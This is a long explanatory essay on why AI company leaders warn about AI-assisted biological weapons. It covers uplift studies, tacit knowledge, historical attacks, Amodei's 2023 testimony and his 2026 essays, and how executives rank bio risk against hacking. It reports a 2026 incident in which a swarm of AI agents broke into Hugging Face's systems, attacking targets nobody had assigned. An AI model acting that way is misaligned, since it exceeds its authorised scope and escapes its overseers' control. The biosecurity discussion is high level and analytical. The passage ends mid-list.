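# Why AI company leaders warn about biological weapons

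## What does it mean for AI to give uplift towards a biological weapon?

A biological weapon uses a living organism such as a bacterium or a virus, or a poison that an organism makes, to harm people, animals or crops. Most countries have renounced such weapons by treaty, and very few groups outside government have made one. Since 2023 the heads of three AI companies have warned that their products could enable more such groups to do so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised the danger in testimony to the US Senate in July 2023. The other two are Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models and AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

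Uplift is the usual word for the extra ability a person gains from an AI system, compared with using only the internet and other ordinary sources. Libraries and search engines also help people, so the company leaders' warning has to be about this extra ability. Novice uplift is uplift to people without training in biology.

### A comparison with a baseline

Researchers use the word "uplift" in different ways. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) stays close to the definition above, using it for the added ability of a non-expert to plan or carry out a high-consequence attack, compared with using public tools alone. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and company policies usually place biology in this category.) A methods paper, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized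 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), lists several competing usages. RAND, an American research institute, counts any rise in human performance. The UK government's AI testing institute focuses on bad actors and harmful tasks. According to the same paper, OpenAI rarely uses the term, and when it does, it means the change from one model version to the next. That description looks too narrow, since OpenAI tested GPT-4 with human participants in 2024 and reported at most a "mild uplift", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026).

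*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) used a harmless task to measure uplift from a chatbot against a baseline of internet access. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked at a laboratory bench tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, now an old model. On the first attempt, one person in the internet group finished the whole task, compared with three in the chatbot group.

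The chatbot group had two more successes out of five than the internet group. The same chatbot would have shown a different amount of uplift against a different comparison group. If the comparison group had had no sources at all, presumably none of them would have finished, and all three of the chatbot group's successes would have counted as uplift, although the web alone might well have produced one of them. If the comparison group had worked beside a patient technician, the chatbot might have added nothing or done worse, since volunteers complained that o1's long answers slowed them down.

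Ten people are far too few to rule out chance, as the researchers say themselves. They also concluded that their task was too easy. Volunteers without the chatbot mostly managed it in the end, partly because staff stepped in with advice when someone got stuck. If nearly everyone in the comparison group succeeds, an experiment cannot detect uplift even where it exists, so Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. (A task that defeats everyone in both groups would hide uplift just as well.)

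Researchers deliberately use harmless stand-ins, such as insulin, to measure uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review written for governments, explains that a study of real weapons work could break national security law or the treaties on biological and chemical weapons. Publishing the results could also be dangerous. Every figure for uplift therefore depends on a judgement about how well the stand-in matches real weapons work. The measurements so far conflict.

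### From intent to harm

Between wanting to cause an outbreak and causing one lie four broad stages: planning, obtaining materials, production and release.

Planning depends mostly on information, which a chatbot is well suited to provide. It can pull scattered sources together, explain jargon, and point out things the user did not know to ask about. But the information was never very scarce. *AI and Biorisk*, Batalis's explainer on the tools of autumn 2023, shows how much basic biology school courses, online lectures and published papers already teach. Information alone does not secure materials, because sellers' checks, the law and money all stand in the way. Production requires equipment and, above all, skill, and release also requires practical competence. In explaining why most attempts by non-state groups failed, the Federation of American Scientists lists the difficulty of acquiring,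 growing, scaling up and weaponising pathogens, all of which come after planning.

Help gives the most uplift at a stage where people usually fail, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a determined person has a nine in ten chance of getting through planning and a one in ten chance at each of the other three stages. If the stages are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about one in 1,100. A flawless planning assistant would improve that only to one in 1,000. An assistant that instead raised the chance at the production stage from one in ten to five in ten would make the whole attempt five times as likely to succeed.

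This is why people who study uplift pay attention to tacit knowledge, the practical laboratory skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguishes three kinds. "Somatic" knowledge is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, and he expects AI to have little effect on it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that people could put into words but usually don't. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. He thinks a good AI assistant could make the last two less of a barrier, and that laboratory robots might one day reduce the need for physical skill too.

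While the Los Alamos team was preparing its study, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could listen and watch through a camera kept telling volunteers to press the red button on machines that had no red button. The text-based model the team used afterwards seemed not to have this problem. The episode could suggest that fluent advice may be far removed from actual lab work, or that such faults disappear quickly. Biosecurity experts disagree about how strong a barrier tacit knowledge is.

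### Who the user is, and which AI

"AI" here refers to two different kinds of tool. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude learns mainly from text and answers questions in plain language. Sandbrink introduced the term "biological design tool" for AI that learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and helps scientists design new proteins or other biological agents. He worries that chatbots give more people access to existing capabilities, and that design tools increase the maximum harm a skilled group could do.

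What either kind adds depends on who uses it. The table draws on Batalis, Sandbrink and a 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares.

| User | General chatbot | Biological design tool |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Finds and explains published information faster; skill, equipment and materials remain obstacles | Little use without training, unless a chatbot operates the tool |
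| Trained biologist | Speed, troubleshooting and a way into neighbouring fields | Better candidate designs and less trial and error |
| State programme | Small relative gain, because its staff already know the subject | Possibly more predictable weapons, which governments might find more attractive |

The rows overlap somewhat. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more from a chatbot than complete beginners do, because they can ask better questions and spot bad answers. Researchers also define these groups differently. Gupta and colleagues required their biology "non-experts" to have passed at least one relevant college course, whereas the Los Alamos volunteers needed only to have no laboratory experience. A small relative gain for a state could still matter more in absolute terms than a large one for an amateur, since the state has the laboratories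 and specialists to exploit it.

Batalis and Sandbrink both point out that more people may try to make a biological weapon if they merely believe a chatbot has made it feasible. Comparing success rates would not measure this effect.

The columns are also becoming less distinct. In 2023 Batalis judged that novices were unlikely to use design tools successfully, because the tools required both scientific and programming knowledge. By early 2026 developers were adding chat interfaces to these tools, and general AI agents could operate them for a user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found little research on how much this helps a beginner, however. Chan and colleagues describe a case in which Claude, a general model, by itself designed new proteins that worked in laboratory tests.

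An AI-generated design is a prediction, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* notes that someone must physically make the sequence and test it to find out whether it works. Researchers have used AI to generate whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and some proved viable. But according to Chan and colleagues, no published study has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to laboratory confirmation.

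All the users in the table are people. An AI agent that started such a project on its own initiative would be a different kind of danger. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence that one has done so.

Almost all of the knowledge involved is what biologists call dual use, meaning that it serves both medicine and weapons. Batalis notes that the techniques that might worry a security official are mostly everyday laboratory methods. Tools can be dual use too. In 2022, researchers took a drug-discovery model built to avoid toxic molecules and got it to propose toxic ones instead. An AI company therefore cannot simply remove the dangerous part of biology from a model and keep the rest, because removing enough virology to stop the model from helping an attacker may also stop it from helping a vaccine laboratory.

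### What the history shows

Even the governments that ran large biological weapons programmes in the twentieth century struggled to produce usable weapons. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but, as Sandbrink recounts, never put them into its war plans, because they had a short shelf life and might harm friendly troops. Iraq built them but did not use them, probably because it doubted they would work and feared retaliation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons, but secretly continued its programme on an enormous scale. The secrecy made it hard to coordinate large teams of scientists.

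There have been few known biological attacks by anyone other than governments. Members of the Rajneeshee cult poisoned people in Oregon in 1984. In 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American politicians and news organisations, and five people died. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory. If that is right, the attack was the work of an expert insider and is a poor precedent for what a novice could do with AI's help.

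The most commonly cited case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult whose lead biologist had a doctorate in virology. Its biological efforts failed. Sandbrink reports one hypothesis, that the scientist misunderstood a basic fact about the agent he was trying to produce, which is the kind of mistake a chatbot could correct. In another project he had the relevant written procedures but could not make a laboratory step work. Sandbrink thinks an AI assistant might have helped him succeed there too, which is possible but can't be checked, and he allows that the cult also failed for other reasons. Aum's most notorious attack, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, used the nerve agent sarin, which is a chemical weapon. The cult's biological record is evidence that biological mass murder is hard for a small group, though people sometimes cite Aum as proof that a small group can carry it out.

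Anthrax does not normally pass from person to person, and sarin never does, so the harm from weapons like these is roughly proportional to how much the attacker makes and how well he spreads it. A contagious agent can harm many more people than the attacker exposes, because those infected can infect others. If each infected person infects two others, the tenth round of infection alone brings 2¹⁰, or 1,024, new cases for every person infected at the start. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or change their behaviour, but they can infect a very large number of people first. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that COVID-19 has killed at least nine million people.

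Contagion also makes control harder. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons by guarding a scarce material, but biological agents start from things that are abundant in nature, as Romero-Severson and colleagues point out, and they copy themselves. Most armies would consider this spread a defect, since an epidemic does not stop at the front line, but a group that wants as many deaths as possible would not. Sandbrink considers terrorism with an AI-designed pathogen a low-probability scenario, because very few people have such a motive and the design work would still take skill, time and resources. He takes it seriously anyway because the result could be worse than anything nature has produced.

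## What have Amodei, Altman and Hassabis said about biological weapons since 2023?

On 25 July 2023, Dario Amodei testified to a US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and spent much of his opening statement on biology. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, testified beside him. Seven AI companies, including Anthropic, had announced voluntary safety commitments with the White House the previous Friday, and the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, wanted ideas for binding law.

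### The testimony of July 2023

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when he expected them. The short-term risks, which already existed or soon would, were biased or false answers, propaganda, and harm to privacy and copyright. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI systems might become so much better at science and engineering that people could misuse them to cause large-scale destruction, "particularly in the domain of biology". Long-term risks would come from systems that act on their own and could, at the extreme, threaten humanity as a whole. He asked the senators to concentrate on the medium-term risks.

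Anthropic had spent the previous six months studying, with biosecurity experts, whether chatbots could contribute to the misuse of biology. Amodei only outlined the findings and offered to brief senators privately on the rest. He said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of 2023 could already fill in some of those steps, but "incompletely and unreliably".

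The steps Amodei described belong to production, where help matters more than in planning. His claim is puzzling, though, because chatbots learn mainly from text. If a model can provide information that a Google search can't, it has presumably pieced that information together from scattered specialist writing or worked it out. Amodei didn't tell the senators which. Because he withheld the details, for good reason, they also couldn't judge how much of the missing knowledge was tacit.

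Amodei then wrote that extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years suggested "a substantial risk" that AI would be able to fill in all the missing pieces if nobody put appropriate guardrails in place. The transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) shows that he left this condition out of his spoken statement. The omission changes the forecast from one about models without safeguards to one about the models people actually use. The written forecast could be correct even if no member of the public ever got such help from a chatbot.

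Amodei's extrapolation drew partly on estimates of how fast AI systems were growing in power. He measured that power, roughly, by multiplying the number of chips used to train a system, the speed of those chips and the efficiency of the training algorithms. He wrote that the number of chips was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years. These figures measure what goes into a model, and he offered no formula for converting them into skill at guiding someone through laboratory work. The date therefore rested on his judgement that the gaps his experts had found would close about as fast as other gaps had.

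He also named cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology as fields open to this kind of misuse, and called biology "one of our greatest concerns". Anthropic had done the research in biology, the only field for which he gave the senators any findings.

### The senators' response

Reuters reported that senators of both parties had expressed alarm, with a focus on a possible biological attack. According to the transcript, Blumenthal raised the subject, but three other senators asked no questions about it, though they may have been alarmed too. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked who owned shares in Anthropic, how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of chips, and what OpenAI's contractors in Kenya earned. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, asked about faked election material and telephone scams. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, asked about privacy and musicians'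 livelihoods.

Blumenthal had read Amodei's written testimony, which put the most severe biological dangers two to three years away. In his opening remarks, Blumenthal said they were two years away, or possibly less. He later imagined a superhuman AI that would, on its own, develop a pandemic virus or decide to contaminate Washington's water supply. The testimony had described a different danger, in which a person uses AI to help carry out an attack. Amodei distinguished the two in his reply, saying that the biological risks were two to three years away and that the risks from truly autonomous systems were further off, though perhaps not by much.

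Amodei also seemed to grow more confident during the afternoon. In his prepared statement, he wrote of "a substantial risk" that AI would fill in the missing pieces. Answering Blumenthal, he described the biological risks as "likely to come" in two to three years. Near the end, Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do at once, and Amodei told him to aim for 2025 or 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024". Without restraints in place by then, he said, "we're going to have a really bad time". People tend to speak more loosely when answering questions, so the prepared statement, which was conditional and described a risk, is probably the fairer one to hold him to. Whether it turned out to be right depends on the studies of how much AI models help.

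Amodei was less worried about the AI models available at the time. Reuters reported him as saying that AI could not yet help build a biological weapon, which is a little more reassuring than what he actually said, that it could fill in some of the steps, but unreliably. When Blumenthal asked about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, Amodei said that those released so far carried relatively limited risks. He worried about future ones, because a developer can cut off a user who misuses a model only if it has kept control of that model.

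The two professors agreed with his general point. Bengio said that as openly released systems improved, people with bad intentions would need less expertise in biological weapons or hacking. Russell wanted the government to force companies to withdraw any system that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build biological weapons.

Blumenthal saw this as a reason to create a new federal body that would set rules and fund research into countermeasures. Amodei had asked for tests that new models must pass before release, with the misuse of biology among the top priorities, and for a more secure supply chain for AI chips.

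### January 2026: from forecast to present capability

Two and a half years later, in the middle of the period his forecast covered, Amodei returned to the subject at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. The essay discusses five kinds of danger from AI and places biological weapons in the second, misuse for destruction. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, dates the essay to 26 January and considers its remedies more worth reading than its warnings. For the history of Amodei's claims about biology, however, the warnings matter more, because they are now partly about the present.

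He wrote that chatbots "are approaching (or may already have reached)" the knowledge needed to create and release biological weapons from start to finish. In 2023 they could fill in only some of the steps, and did so badly. The new claim is close to his earlier forecast, and he made it at about the time he had predicted, but it concerns only knowledge. A model could contain the information for every step and still be a poor guide for someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

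Amodei wrote that, beyond static knowledge, he worried that a chatbot could guide a person of average ability through a complicated process over weeks or months, helping with each problem as it arose, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer. He was more cautious about whether models could do this. He believed they were probably nearing the point where a model without safeguards could help someone with a degree in science or engineering, but not in biology, get through the whole process. Anthropic's public products have such safeguards.

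In his 2023 testimony, Amodei described those who would gain from AI's help only as "a much larger set of actors". By 2026 he was describing a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people but lacks the discipline or skill. He feared that AI could raise such a person to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. Novice uplift was still his main concern, and he gave skilled attackers much less space, noting in a sentence that AI might enable them to cause destruction on an even larger scale.

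Amodei also wrote that Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 showed that models might be giving "substantial uplift" in several areas that mattered, and might have made a person two or three times as likely to succeed. As a result, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and several later models under stricter safeguards. A multiple like this means little without the starting probability. Tripling a one-in-1,100 chance of completing an attack gives about one in 370, while tripling a one-in-five chance gives three in five. In the essay, Amodei did not give a starting probability or say what counted as success. If success meant completing a test task, tripling a volunteer's chance of it would not show that the volunteer was three times as likely to carry out an attack.

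Amodei also made a claim about models far more capable than any that existed in January 2026. Living things build their proteins and DNA from molecules that, like gloves, are left- or right-handed. "Mirror life" would be built from the opposite forms. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against creating it, because the enzymes that break down biological material might not work on it, and it could then spread without limit. They thought mirror bacteria might be possible within "one to few decades". Amodei suggested that a sufficiently powerful AI might find out how to make such an organism much sooner, and help someone do it. He acknowledged substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create mirror life and what it would do. This danger differs from the one he had described to the Senate, in which AI spread an existing ability to more people, because here AI would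 help create something that nobody can yet make.

It is hard to tell how confident Amodei was overall. He opened the essay by warning that nothing in it was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". But in the pages on biology he wrote of "a serious risk of a major attack", with casualties potentially in the millions, when the danger is added up across millions of people and a few years. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as it became widely possible, and he said that people who want to kill at random may not have the patience for months of laboratory work. So he was now fairly sure that the models were close to being dangerous, but much less sure that anyone would use them for an attack. His prepared statement of 2023 had not made this distinction, and went from what the models would be able to do to a "grave threat" to national security without discussing how many people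 would want to try.

### June 2026: "may soon follow"

Hacking was the most prominent danger in Amodei's next long essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He wrote that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that the most advanced systems posed "very real risks to cybersecurity". His only comment on biology was that he believed its risks "may soon follow".

Amodei's warnings have not grown steadily more alarming. In 2023 he said the missing pieces were two to three years away. In January 2026 he thought models might already have the necessary knowledge, but in June he described the risk as still on its way. The January and June statements can both be true if models had the knowledge, or nearly had it, but the biological risk was not yet evident in the way the cyber risk was. Quoting only the January essay makes him sound more certain than he was.

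Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei thought President Trump's executive order on AI did not go far enough. He asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government would be able to block a model that presented unacceptable risks. In January, he had suggested only that the time for a law aimed at biological weapons "may be approaching soon".

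To explain the change, Amodei wrote that the exact form of the risks was unclear in 2023 and 2024, and that Anthropic had concluded the right policy then was transparency, meaning that companies should have to disclose their safety procedures and test results. This account simplifies his record. In July 2023 he told the Senate that new models should have to pass a battery of safety tests before release, and he suggested in writing that Congress could go beyond the White House commitments by making such tests compulsory. He had also already made the comparison with cars and aeroplanes. The June 2026 proposal is more detailed than the 2023 one, but in substance he had returned to a position he had held before.

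### The first joint statement

Altman also testified to the Senate in 2023, before Amodei did. At the July hearing, Bengio recalled Altman's warning that if the technology went wrong, it could go terribly wrong. That warning was broad enough to include biological weapons but did not name them. In spring 2023, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a one-sentence public statement on the risk of human extinction from AI, which Amodei mentioned in his testimony. The signatories ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war to show how seriously governments should take AI, but they did not claim that AI might help someone start a pandemic.

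In June 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis called in a joint letter for laws to prevent people from using AI to create biological weapons, Semafor reported. The laws they wanted mainly concerned the sale of made-to-order DNA. The letter was the first joint statement on the subject from the three rivals, who had publicly disagreed about many other issues.

By signing the letter, Altman and Hassabis endorsed a statement about what AI can do now. They and Amodei wrote that AI systems "outperform PhD-level virologists" on many biotech questions and that people could use these systems to make deadly pathogens. This is more guarded than Amodei's January essay, which suggested that models might already have knowledge of the whole process from creation to release. The letter compares AI with specialists only at answering questions, which researchers can test. Producing a weapon also takes more than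 answering questions better than a virologist.

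## Do AI executives cite biological weapons more than other dangers?

Altman, Amodei and Hassabis showed that they take AI-assisted biological weapons seriously by signing the June letter, but their signatures don't show whether they worry more about another danger. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column said in July 2026 that its writers privately ask almost every AI leader which risk worries them most, and that almost all of them name "a killer pathogen" that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop.

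### Private answers

The column doesn't say who these leaders were, how many there were or when they answered. Almost all of eight people would be much weaker evidence than almost all of eighty. Nobody outside Axios can check the answers. They are still some evidence, since an unnamed person has less to gain from a remark than someone giving a speech. But a leader talking privately to a journalist knows that the journalist may write about it, as these journalists did.

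Because the question also calls for a single answer, a leader who considers a pathogen slightly worse than an AI system nobody can control would give the same reply as one who worries about almost nothing but pathogens. Axios adds that an AI-assisted pandemic "isn't a likely scenario", so the leaders may have been ranking dangers by how bad they would be. We can't tell from their answers how often they bring up biology unprompted.

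AI executives who warn about pathogens may not all have the same attack in mind. Axios describes a state-backed or well-funded attacker who uses a powerful model to create a new pathogen. Amodei's January essay was mainly about a loner with little skill. Two leaders could both warn about a pathogen but disagree about who is dangerous and which safeguards would help.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, gave a different account of what people in the industry say privately. According to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it might kill everyone before 2030. He said executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. The quoted remarks don't mention a pathogen. He and Axios may have heard the same fear, since AI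 could kill people through a pandemic, but his description fits an uncontrollable AI system at least as well. He didn't name his sources either.

### The survey behind the column

Axios supports its claim with a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, so the experts answered anonymously over three rounds, read each other's reasons, and could change their answers.

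Axios reports the headline figures correctly. The experts estimated a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 from AI's "dangerous capabilities", and a 12% chance from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks. Both estimates are for a scenario in which governments and companies make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Without such efforts, the estimates were 21.5% and 21.0%.

None of these percentages is an estimate for biology alone. "Dangerous capabilities" covers weapons development, deception, manipulation, political strategy, hacking, and AI systems' ability to copy themselves. The other category combines cyberattacks and autonomous weapons with CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, so an expert who worried only about malware could have given it a high score.

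The definition of catastrophe is also broad. An event qualified if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable damage to society, such as the collapse of democratic norms, so a cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. Axios also calls the second 12% "another 12%", which could lead readers to add the two figures, but Saeri and colleagues warn that the categories overlap. They give the example of an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon, which could belong in both.

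Other dangers scored about as high. Assuming the same efforts to reduce risk, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12% for environmental harm, 11% for inequality and unemployment, and 11% for concentrated power. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), which announced the results in June, led with the threat to national security, finance and information technology.

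A separate question tests Axios' claim better because it asked the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, but only 26.8% of the experts chose it, followed by concentrated power (23.5%), disinformation (22.1%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). The first and last of these categories include biological weapons. Even if no expert chose both, at most 48.4% chose either one, so more than half left both out of their top three.

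That is far from the near-unanimous answer Axios heard, but the two groups were different. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the panel included university researchers, government policymakers, and people who manage AI risk at banks and other large companies. They might worry about different things from the people who run AI laboratories, so the survey is only weak evidence against Axios' claim about AI leaders.

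### What the three men say in public

A full test would count the dangers that executives name in every speech, interview and company document. A few major essays and speeches from 2026 allow a rougher comparison. Amodei published an essay in January and another, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in September. Semafor summarised the main dangers in the January essay as AI seizing power, repression by autocratic states, and individuals making biological weapons. Altman spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Hassabis published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, in July and spoke at a Dublin conference in October.

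| Text | Most prominent dangers | Place of biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | AI seizing power, repression, biological weapons | One of the main dangers, discussed at length |
| Amodei, September | Very fast progress, swarms of hacking agents | Listed together with cyberattacks |
| Altman, September | Loss of control, concentrated power | Not one of his two main dangers |
| Hassabis, July | Cyberattacks now, control of AI systems later | A threat that "may soon emerge", along with nuclear risks |
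| Hassabis, October | Hacking by AI agents | Biology mentioned as a field with good security practices |

Amodei spoke at the same Security Council session as Altman. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is “Risk to Humanity as a Whole”* reported that Altman said AI progress could go "very badly" if people lost control of the future to AI or if a few people used AI to gain too much power. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Amodei warned that AI could enable bioterrorists to create weapons and that models could become too capable for their developers to control.

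Both men feared losing control of AI, but only Amodei gave biological risks as much weight. They differed in emphasis, since Amodei also opposed concentrated power. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) report in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that both men urged the world not to let a single company or country hold the power of AI.

Altman had been making his point about power all year. At a summit in Delhi in February, he called the democratisation of AI "the only fair and safe path forward", according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*. In July, the month of the Axios column, he said one of his biggest concerns was that a single company could end up controlling AI's power, as Politis' *Sam Altman Reveals His Biggest Fear About Artificial Intelligence* reported. He may have given Axios a different answer in private, or Axios may not have asked him.

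Altman's concern about concentrated power can conflict with the concern about biological weapons. Limiting who can use the best models can keep dangerous capabilities from attackers, but it leaves more power with the companies that control those models. Altman told the Security Council that a company or country that believes only it can be trusted with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else". He still signed the June letter, whose main request is for laws on the sale of DNA. That request does not require anyone to restrict access to AI.

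### Before and after the cyber incidents

Amodei's emphasis has changed the most. In his 2023 Senate testimony, biology was the main example of large-scale misuse. Even then, he thought AI systems acting on their own could do more harm in the long run, though the biological danger seemed closer. He repeated that ranking in his June 2026 essay. Looking back at 2023 and 2024, he wrote that AI-made biological weapons might threaten millions of people, while autonomous AI might in extreme cases threaten humanity.

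By June, AI executives were citing hacking more than biological weapons, largely because of what Claude Mythos Preview could do. The shift grew stronger after July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. His two reasons were how fast AI had advanced since about the summer and the Hugging Face attack. As Tom's Guide reported, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He mentioned bioterrorism alongside cyberattacks near the start of the essay, but it wasn't one of his two reasons for slowing down.

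The Hugging Face attack is hard to place in a ranking of dangers because it was both a cyberattack and a loss of control. The agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack. Counting Amodei's warnings about it only under "cyber" would understate how much loss of control concerns him.

Hassabis ordered the dangers in July much as Amodei had in June. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he wrote that cyber risks had already appeared, that nuclear and biological risks might be next, and that keeping control of self-improving systems was a problem "on the horizon". In Dublin he called the recent hacking incidents "early warning shots", according to The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’*. He also mentioned biology there, but as an example of a field whose security practices AI companies should copy.

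The companies now have a joint letter on hacking as well as the one on biology. In August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in warning that there might be only months left to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks. *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*, Rai's round-up of technology leaders' warnings, describes that letter. It mentions biological weapons only in Elon Musk's suggestion that AI companies test each other's models for dangerous behaviour, including attempts to develop such weapons.

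All of this is consistent with what Axios heard. An executive can fear a pandemic most and still talk mostly about hacking, because hacking is in the news and officials want to know what to do about it. But the executives' private answers are a poor guide to what they say in public.

### Warnings and policy requests

Biology has remained more prominent in the executives' requests to governments. Amodei wants compulsory tests in four areas, including biology. Hassabis has proposed a standards body that would test the most advanced models before release for dangerous cyber, biological and deception capabilities, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release.

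Amodei also wants international agreement to start with biology. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that he asked the Security Council to begin with narrow agreements that every country could support, including a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. His September essay also proposed agreements with authoritarian powers. ABC Color's *Director ejecutivo de Anthropic pide desaceleración inmediata en el desarrollo* (2026) describes two kinds of verifiable limit, a ban on military uses of AI in biology and a restriction on how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The ban should be easier to negotiate, since most countries have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. An executive can therefore put a danger first in a list of policy requests because governments are likely to agree on it, even if another danger worries the executive more.

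Amodei's June essay gives more space to jobs than to biological weapons. One of its five parts deals with the economy and employment, and in it he proposes wage insurance, retraining grants and, if AI permanently reduces the demand for workers, long-term income support. Anthropic published a policy framework on job losses at the same time. Amodei mentions biological weapons only briefly, in the part on public safety. This difference in length doesn't mean that he considers unemployment worse than a pandemic.

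The claim that executives cite biology above other dangers fits Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony well. It only partly fits his 2026 record, because biology shared first place in his speech to the Security Council but came behind hacking in his June and September essays. It does not fit what Altman and Hassabis emphasised in the second half of 2026. The evidence for the claim in private conversations comes almost entirely from Axios. The essays and speeches compared here were for legislators, diplomats, conference audiences and general readers, so they can't show whether the companies give investors the same warnings.

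When Amodei describes a person deliberately using AI to kill a very large number of people, his main example is consistently a biological weapon.

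## What reasons do the executives give for the choice, and do they hold?

The executives' fullest reasoning about biology comes from Amodei's testimony and essays and from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI. Much of it would also apply to hacking, but a biological attack could kill more people and would be harder to stop once it had begun.

### Imminence and severity

Bloomberg News' *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) quoted Amodei as telling the senators that the medium-term dangers had the most "alarming combination of imminence and severity". His argument has three premises: AI would be able to help with a large biological attack within two to three years, such an attack would do far more harm than the bias and false answers of existing chatbots, and lawmakers should deal first with dangers that are both near and grave. The first two are empirical,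 but the third depends on a judgement about how to weigh a near danger against a larger, more distant one.

In his written testimony, Amodei said that the larger dangers, from AI systems beyond human control, were too abstract and distant for lawmakers to tackle directly, so it might be best to start with nearer ones "that serve as practice for them". This reason is partly convincing. A government that already tests new models for biological misuse could also test whether they can escape control, as he suggested. But building a filter that blocks questions about pathogens teaches developers little about restraining a system that acts on its own.

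The argument also doesn't single out biology. The written testimony uses the "mix of imminence and severity" to explain why tests should give priority to the misuse of biology, computer systems and radiological materials alike. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei acknowledged that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, including for state espionage, and that biological ones had not. He still put biology first, because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and may be easier to defend against. That position is reasonable, but it no longer rests on imminence, only on severity and the difficulty of defence.

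Even then, he did not rank biology above every other danger. He called biology "by far the area I'm most worried about" in a chapter on individuals and small groups. The next chapter is about governments and other powerful actors that might use AI to seize power, and there he wrote that people should worry about this "likely substantially more so".

### Ability and motive

Amodei's main argument in 2026 builds on an essay that the computer scientist Bill Joy wrote 25 years earlier. Joy feared that new technologies would let individuals cause destruction that had once required large facilities and rare materials. Amodei's version depends on the following premises:

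- Killing on a huge scale takes both motive and ability.
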